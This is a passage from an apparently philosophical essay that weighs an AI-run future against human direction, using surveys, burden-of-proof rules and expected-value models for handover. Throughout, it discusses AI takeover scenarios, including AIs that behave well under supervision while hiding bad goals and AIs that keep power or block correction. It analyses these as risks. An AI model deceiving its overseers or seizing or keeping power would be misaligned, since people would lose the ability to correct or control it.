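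Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040, and to rate the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years later from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer among the 52 who replied was 5 and the mean was 4.4, but 20 per cent expected more bad than good. Optimists thought that designers might build minds to be happy, perhaps because happy workers would be more productive, or that the minds could alter themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists mentioned painful training, tedious work and owners who wouldn't believe their machines could feel anything.

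The scale records a direction and a rough strength, not an amount, so 4.4 does not mean "slightly better than nothing". Suppose nine people expect a small surplus of happiness, worth 1 unit, and a tenth expects a disaster worth −20. Their median is mildly positive, but their average is −1.1. With a trillion humans' worth of welfare at stake, the few who expect something terrible could matter more than the typical answer.

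Respondents also disagreed about welfare in ways unrelated to forecasting. At least one believed that positive welfare doesn't exist, which would rule out a happy future for digital minds. Others thought a machine might have welfare without conscious experience if it had real goals or desires.

The answers also cover a decade in which most respondents expected companies to be the main producers of digital minds. They provide little information about AIs that choose for themselves which minds to create, though a few comments address this. According to one, AIs that had disempowered humanity might try to become conscious out of curiosity. According to another, a superintelligence might have no reason to create conscious minds, or might come to regard belief in consciousness as a passing phase. These possibilities would lead to very different civilisations, and the survey has no probability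 estimates for either.

Caviola and Saad warn that their survey probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously, and most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the LessWrong forum. Specialists in the subject gave a median chance of about 50 per cent that digital minds would exist by 2040, while the seven professional forecasters gave 15 per cent. Seven is too few to show that the specialists were wrong, but a different mix of respondents could have changed the overall figure. However, a survey of 582 AI researchers that Caviola and Saad cite produced fairly similar dates for conscious AI, so self-selection is unlikely to fully explain the results.

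### What the public thinks of extinction

Surveys can measure attitudes more easily than they can forecast the distant future, because people know best what they would accept. What people say still depends heavily on what they have in mind when they answer.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78 per cent of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. They then used a thought experiment adapted from Derek Parfit to test whether people find it *uniquely* bad. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants counted as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was worse than the difference between the first and second, even though it involves far fewer deaths. Some participants saw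 altered versions. The percentages from this experiment exclude people who didn't rank the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
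| With a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The 71 people in the last column were recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. The 86 per cent is based on only 28 of their answers, but the gap between them and everyone else is still very large. People who work on existential risk should be careful about assuming that the public shares their reasons for fearing an AI takeover. Most people seem to think first of the victims, and they give more weight to the lost future when somebody describes it or when fewer people die.

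The public's answers don't fit total utilitarianism very well either. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, the Americans in the first study averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. They might therefore see much less value in a vast civilisation of happy AIs than Shiller or Barnett do.

Schubert and colleagues didn't ask about a civilisation of AIs that outlives humanity. In the utopia version, they told participants that if everybody died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, but an AI successor might preserve both. The survey's percentages don't show whether participants would have judged extinction less harshly if they had known that flourishing AIs would follow it, or more harshly if those AIs had caused it.

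*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, had a similar gap. It asked people whether extinction within the next century would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples and one Chinese sample (579 people in total), 66 to 70 per cent of each sample called it bad, 6 to 10 per cent called it good, and the rest said neither. Most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering, so their answers are weak evidence about a slow and voluntary replacement by AIs. On average, though, they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations.

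The wording of a question can also change how much people seem to care. In one of the American samples, 63 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked the other American sample to rank eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can readily call an issue the top priority when they don't have to compare it with others. They might just as readily say yes if a poll asked whether humans should stay in charge, but answer differently if keeping control meant giving up cures for diseases.

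### Who would accept AI rule

The evidence on whether people close to the technology support AI rule is much more anecdotal. After living in San Francisco for only three weeks, Teslo reported overhearing people there say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, though this view didn't seem popular. Support for handing control to AI seemed much more common, including among people whose work is to keep humanity alive. Teslo also found that many people put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or higher.

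These are one newcomer's impressions of conversations in one city, so they can't be used to estimate how many people hold these views. They do show that some people who build AI sincerely hold them, and why a polling percentage might mislead. The AI company employee who told Teslo he was resigned to handover would have to say yes if a pollster asked whether it was better than everyone dying, but might well say no if asked whether it was better than people safely keeping control. If the poll didn't name an alternative, whether he was counted as a supporter or an opponent would depend on which one he imagined.

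## Who has to prove what

With so little evidence, people tend to argue about who should supply it. In 2024 Matthew Barnett wrote that the idea that aligning AI with human wishes would lead to more conscious beings "should be proven, not merely assumed". When he returned to the subject in 2025, a reader told him that he couldn't just call the other side speciesist and shift the burden of proof. Barnett replied that an AI civilisation could be far more or far less valuable than a human one, and that people should suspend judgement until they know more.

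The burden of proof in argument concerns what to believe when nobody has good evidence, and the burden in action concerns what to do in the meantime. Settling the first can be a reasonable way to end an argument, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do. A court that can't work out whether a defendant is guilty still has to send him to prison or let him go. It lets him go because it has a rule for cases where proof is missing, and the acquittal is not evidence that he is innocent. Companies and governments are in a similar position, because they will build powerful AI or hold back before anyone knows how good or bad an AI-run future would be.

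### The more specific claim

One common rule puts the burden on whoever makes the more specific claim. If one person says a missing cat is somewhere in town and another says it is in the church tower, the second needs better evidence. Pessimists think this rule favours them, because very few of the possible ways to arrange a galaxy would make a good future. But optimists can use the same rule, because "almost worthless" covers only values within 0.001 of zero on Forethought's scale from 0 to 1, and an AI civilisation might fall anywhere on that scale.

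How specific a claim looks depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. The cubes with sides under half a metre cover half of the possible lengths but only an eighth of the possible volumes, though they are the same cubes. Good futures likewise take up a tiny part of the space of arrangements and a large part of the scale of value. (The counting argument for bad goals has the same weakness.)

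The rule does work when one claim includes another, which is why "worthless" needs more support than "worse". *Success without dignity* applies it fairly when it argues that luck *could* be enough to avoid an AI takeover, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees. The claim about luck is modest, and denying it means ruling out every lucky escape. But "wonderful" and "worthless" don't include each other, so the rule gives neither side of the main dispute an advantage.

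### Why bad futures are easier to argue for

Someone arguing that an AI-run future could go badly only has to describe one way it might happen and make each step believable, while someone arguing that it would go well has to answer every such account. Similarly, an engineer can condemn a bridge after finding one bad crack but has to inspect the whole bridge before declaring it safe.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "survival story" for an account of how humanity might survive the arrival of very powerful AI. In one such story, the AIs could destroy humanity but don't, because people have given them human values. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt this story, partly because they expect AIs to form goals that conflict with ours. For the AI-run future to be good as well, the AIs or the beings they create must also have lives that matter, those lives must go well, and competition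 and threats mustn't ruin them. If a good future needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90 per cent chance given that the earlier ones have, the chance of all ten is about 35 per cent.

This doesn't make a worthless future likely, even if it is easy to describe how one might come about. The AIs would also have to become powerful enough, have the wrong goals, win, and then want nothing worth having. If each of these has a 70 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 24 per cent. Some of the ten conditions for a good future may also depend on one another. For example, if enough powerful AIs cared about how everyone's life went, they would look for whatever was going wrong and fix it.

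*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes pessimists for relying on this kind of possibility. A coworker's home-made cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The essay applies the same standard to the suspicion that friendly AIs are hiding alien motives. The essay is right that a possibility alone shouldn't convince anybody. But we trust coworkers because we know a great deal about them as a group, including how rarely they harm people who couldn't have stopped them, and we have no such record for AIs that could get away with harming us.

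Present systems also provide better evidence of bad character than of good, because a bad AI has a reason to behave well under supervision, while a good one has little reason to behave badly. In the earlier example, passing a supervised year raised the chance that an AI was good only from 90 to 90.4 per cent, but failing would lower it to 64 per cent. Nobody can observe a whole AI civilisation in advance, so optimists may be short of evidence even if they are right. Their failure to prove their case is therefore weaker evidence against it than it would be if proof were easy to get.

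### If a civilisation would remain

Many people think the size of the future determines what we should do, however little anyone can prove. Their reasoning comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Galaxies last for billions of years, so colonizing them a few decades late loses almost nothing compared with never colonizing them. Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

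Barnett argued in 2025 that this reasoning works for an asteroid but doesn't apply to AI, because AIs that took over would probably settle the galaxies themselves. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett 2026) calls such a takeover a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but it wouldn't prevent the 10²³ or more future lives that Bostrom had in mind. Barnett suspects that people who apply the argument to AI anyway are attached to the human species as such.

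The best reply is that Bostrom did not limit existential risk to extinction. His definition includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a takeover by AIs that wasted the galaxies would count. Barnett is right that the argument needs a further premise about how much worse the AIs would do, but for a total utilitarian, they wouldn't have to do much worse for the argument to work. If cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, cutting the risk of takeover by one point is worth that delay multiplied by the share of value that a takeover would lose.

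| Value of the AI civilisation compared with the human one | Delay worth accepting to make takeover one point less likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million years |
| A sixth, as Greenblatt guesses | 8.3 million years |
| 99 per cent | 100,000 years |
| The same | None |
| 1 per cent better | None, since preventing takeover would itself be a loss |

Which of the two civilisations would be better matters far more here than how much better it would be. If nobody had any idea which would be better, these huge numbers would be no reason for either delay or haste. Barnett's opponents think they do have some idea. One reader of the 2025 argument, like Shah before, expected future humans to share far more of our values than AIs would, and Barnett again replied that AIs trained on our writing wouldn't be arbitrary minds. They disagree about the evidence, and assigning the burden of proof won't resolve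 that.

Barnett also demands that supporters of delay show it would change the far future permanently, not merely postpone an AI-run world. He points out that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years. A reader of the 2026 essay replied that some long forecasts are easier. Someone five million years ago who learned that humans were coming could have guessed that they would dominate chimpanzees, without foreseeing any details. A takeover is also lasting by definition, so a delay that prevented one would have a lasting effect.

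But Barnett's demand is fair when delay would only postpone the same takeover. He expects this to be the usual case, because planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong, not because people stopped developing them. That history is a less useful guide to an AI system that could stop people from fixing it.

### Whoever would change things

Another rule puts the burden on whoever wants to change the status quo. Humans are in charge now, so this rule seems to favour human direction. The usual objection is that people like existing arrangements too much. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a cheaper but less reliable one. In each group, about 60 per cent preferred the service they already had, and only about 6 per cent preferred the other group's.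 They can't all have happened to start with the service that suited them.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence, we ask whether they think it would also be bad to reduce it. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. That would be a coincidence, because most amounts could be improved by a small change in one direction. If they have no explanation, we have reason to suspect bias.

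For AI, the quantity might be the share of important decisions that AIs make. Anyone who thinks this share should be neither higher nor lower than it is today has to explain why. But many people who oppose AI rule would like companies and governments to use less AI now, so they pass the test easily.

A second version, the Double Reversal Test, begins with a poison in the water that will slightly damage everyone's brain. People take a gene therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than people were at the start. Hardly anybody would put the poison back to prevent this, so it is hard to see why raising intelligence would have been bad before the poisoning.

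In a similar invented case for AI, a disease impairs politicians' judgement, and an AI council takes over enough of their work to keep government as good as it was. When the disease goes away, people might well keep the council. That would show that some of the opposition to AI in government comes from its being new. It would not support a handover, because people could still dismiss the council.

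Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best option could easily lie somewhere between two distant points. A change from human to AI rule is about as large as a change can be. They also discuss ways to defend the status quo, and most of these work better as defenses of human rule than of the current level of human intelligence.

| Defence of the status quo | Against raising human intelligence | Against AI rule |
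|---|---|---|
| Evolution or history has fitted us to the present level | Weak, since modern life makes new demands on the mind | Some force, since institutions that need people have reason to serve them |
| The change itself would cost too much | Weak, since schools could rewrite their lessons | Strong if AIs take over by killing people, weaker for a peaceful handover |
| The possible losses are larger than the possible gains | Weak, since cleverer people could also prevent disasters | Disputed, and depends on what the AIs want |
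| We owe nothing to beings who might never exist | Weak, since living people would benefit too | Strong, unless AI rule would also benefit people now alive |

On the third of these, Bostrom and Ord warn that uncertainty alone is no reason to keep things as they are, because a change can also turn out better than anyone imagined. Early hominids debating whether to become as clever as modern humans couldn't have foreseen literature or music. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked another way to meet the burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

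A more basic problem with the status quo rule is that people disagree about what the status quo is. Humans are in charge, but AI is advancing quickly, and someone who wants to stop it is asking for a large change. Barnett favours "a presumption of liberty, not caution", because societies usually enforce caution by restricting what people may do. That puts the burden on whoever wants to slow AI down. The rule favours human direction if the status quo means that humans are in charge, but it favours AI companies if it means what they are currently free to build. It can't settle a dispute when each side can choose the description that suits it.

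### Risks to people who haven't agreed

Safety regulators usually put the burden of proof on whoever wants to expose others to a risk. For example, a company has to test a new drug before selling it, and the public doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. By this rule, a company that might cause an AI takeover, or anyone planning a handover, should have to show that the risk is acceptable. Freedom to innovate is a weak objection, since few people think it includes freedom to endanger everybody else.

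Barnett says he can't think of a historical case in which general caution about events with enormous consequences was clearly the right choice, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. Caution has clearly been right on a smaller scale. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed drugs for the US government, kept asking for better evidence about thalidomide, and so spared the country most of the birth defects the drug caused elsewhere. Britain also didn't have to get industrialisation right the first time, because it could pass factory laws after seeing what factories did to children.

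A stronger objection is that refusing to build AI also leaves people to die. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so there is no safe option. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everybody's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 per cent. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

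At a 97 per cent risk, everyone would still almost certainly die, and the average rises only because the outcomes in the other 3 per cent of cases are so good. Bostrom adds other models, including some in which each extra year matters less than the one before. In models where people can wait for AI to become safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He deliberately considers only people who already exist, so none of these figures measures how good an AI civilisation would be.

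This decision covers everyone, unlike a patient's choice of surgery, and a dying 80-year-old may want to take a chance that a healthy 20-year-old wouldn't. Most people also think it's worse to expose somebody to a new danger than to be slow in finding a cure, though a strict utilitarian would judge both by their results.

If we count only people now alive and assume AI could have prevented every death, a year's delay means about 62 million deaths, and each percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million on average. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. Barnett likewise says that a year's delay would clearly be worth it for a ten-point reduction in risk, but that a decade's delay for a one-point reduction would not. So the rule can properly require AI companies to justify the risks they create, but supporters of delay still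 have to say how much safer it would make everyone.

### The step nobody can take back

The fourth rule puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes something irreversible. This is the most useful of the four, because when people can reverse a choice, their mistakes do less harm and what they learn later is more useful. The rule favours human direction as long as people could still hand over power in future, since they probably couldn't get it back from an AI that wanted to keep it.

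But human choices can be irreversible too. A dictator with obedient AIs might make his rule permanent, and a person who dies while waiting for a cure can't be brought back. So besides asking whether a step is irreversible, we have to ask how much people are likely to learn before they take it, and what else they might lose in the meantime. We can then compare the choices directly instead of arguing about the burden of proof.

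Suppose that the best feasible future is worth 1 and a future under human direction is worth 0.3. An AI-run future has a 40 per cent chance of being worth 1, and otherwise it is worth nothing. These figures are invented. Handing over now is then worth 0.4, which is better than keeping humans in charge forever. But people could also wait and find out more. If waiting costs 1 per cent of all value and reveals for certain how AI rule would turn out, they will hand over in the good case and keep control in the bad one. That is worth

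0.99 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.57.

They might also learn nothing, in which case they would hand over slightly late and get 0.99 × 0.4. If the chance of learning the truth is *p*, waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.4 + 0.18*p*), which is more than 0.4 whenever *p* is above about 2 per cent. So even someone who thinks AI rule is the better bet today should wait, unless they have almost no chance of learning the truth.

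If waiting loses only time, 1 per cent is also a very high estimate of the loss. By Bostrom's calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, a loss that large corresponds to a delay of about 10 million years. For a total utilitarian, a 50-year wait would be worthwhile if the chance of learning the truth were greater than about one in nine million.

Other losses from waiting could be much larger. A war might destroy civilisation, or a tyrant might take over for good. With an even chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 0.49 before these losses are counted, so it remains the better choice until they reach about 18 per cent of all value. An 18 per cent chance of permanent human tyranny would be enough to reach that point if the tyranny made the future worthless. If human lock-in only fixed the future at 0.3, the chance of it would have to reach 47 per cent, because people would keep what they had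 and lose only the option of something better.

People who are more confident in AI have less to gain from waiting.

| Chance that AI rule would be good | Value of handing over now | Value if people learn the truth first, at no cost | Most that waiting can cost, with an even chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.8% |

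Someone who puts the chance of a good AI future below 30 per cent would keep humans in charge anyway, since that option's value of 0.3 is then higher. So people can disagree widely about what AIs would be like and still agree not to hand over yet, unless they are already nearly certain that the AI future would be good or think that waiting is dangerous. If a bad AI future were worse than nothing, at −0.5, handing over at 40 per cent odds would be worth 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the case for waiting would be stronger.

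This argument is about handover, because nobody gets to choose in a takeover. But preventing a takeover keeps the choice open, so even people who hope that AIs will eventually rule have a reason to prevent one.

### When waiting teaches nothing, or nobody acts on it

How people use the extra time matters more than how long they wait, and a long pause without better tests might achieve very little. Suppose they spend the time on supervised trials that 99 per cent of good AIs and 95 per cent of bad ones pass. Starting from 40 per cent odds that the AI is good, they would hand over to an AI that passed and keep control if it failed. That plan is worth only 0.406, so the trials are a waste if they lose more than about 1.5 per cent of all value. If only 5 per cent of bad AIs passed, the figure would be 0.57, and the trials would be worth running even if they lost almost 30 per cent of all value.

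Waiting also assumes that those in charge later will choose well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* criticises the idea that humanity should survive now because it can always choose extinction later, since in the worst futures people have lost the power to make that choice or don't want to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, similarly expect most of the possible future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, including misaligned AIs, who would make worse decisions than we would. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, argues that any effort to secure a long, happy future also raises the chance of a long, miserable one.

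This criticism is strongest against an immediate handover. If people handed over power by mistake, a good AI might return it, but there would be little need for it to, and a bad AI would keep it. One reader of the option value essay remarked that long reflection by paperclip maximisers is no comfort if they are deciding whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

It applies to human rulers as well. In the example, waiting has an advantage only because people would hand over power if they learned that AI rule would be good. Suppose they are sure to learn the truth, and lose nothing in doing so, but might still refuse to give up power. Waiting is then better than handing over now only if they are more than about 36 per cent likely to hand over power on learning that AI rule would be good. If they would keep power whatever they learned, waiting is worth 0.3, the same as never asking the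 question.
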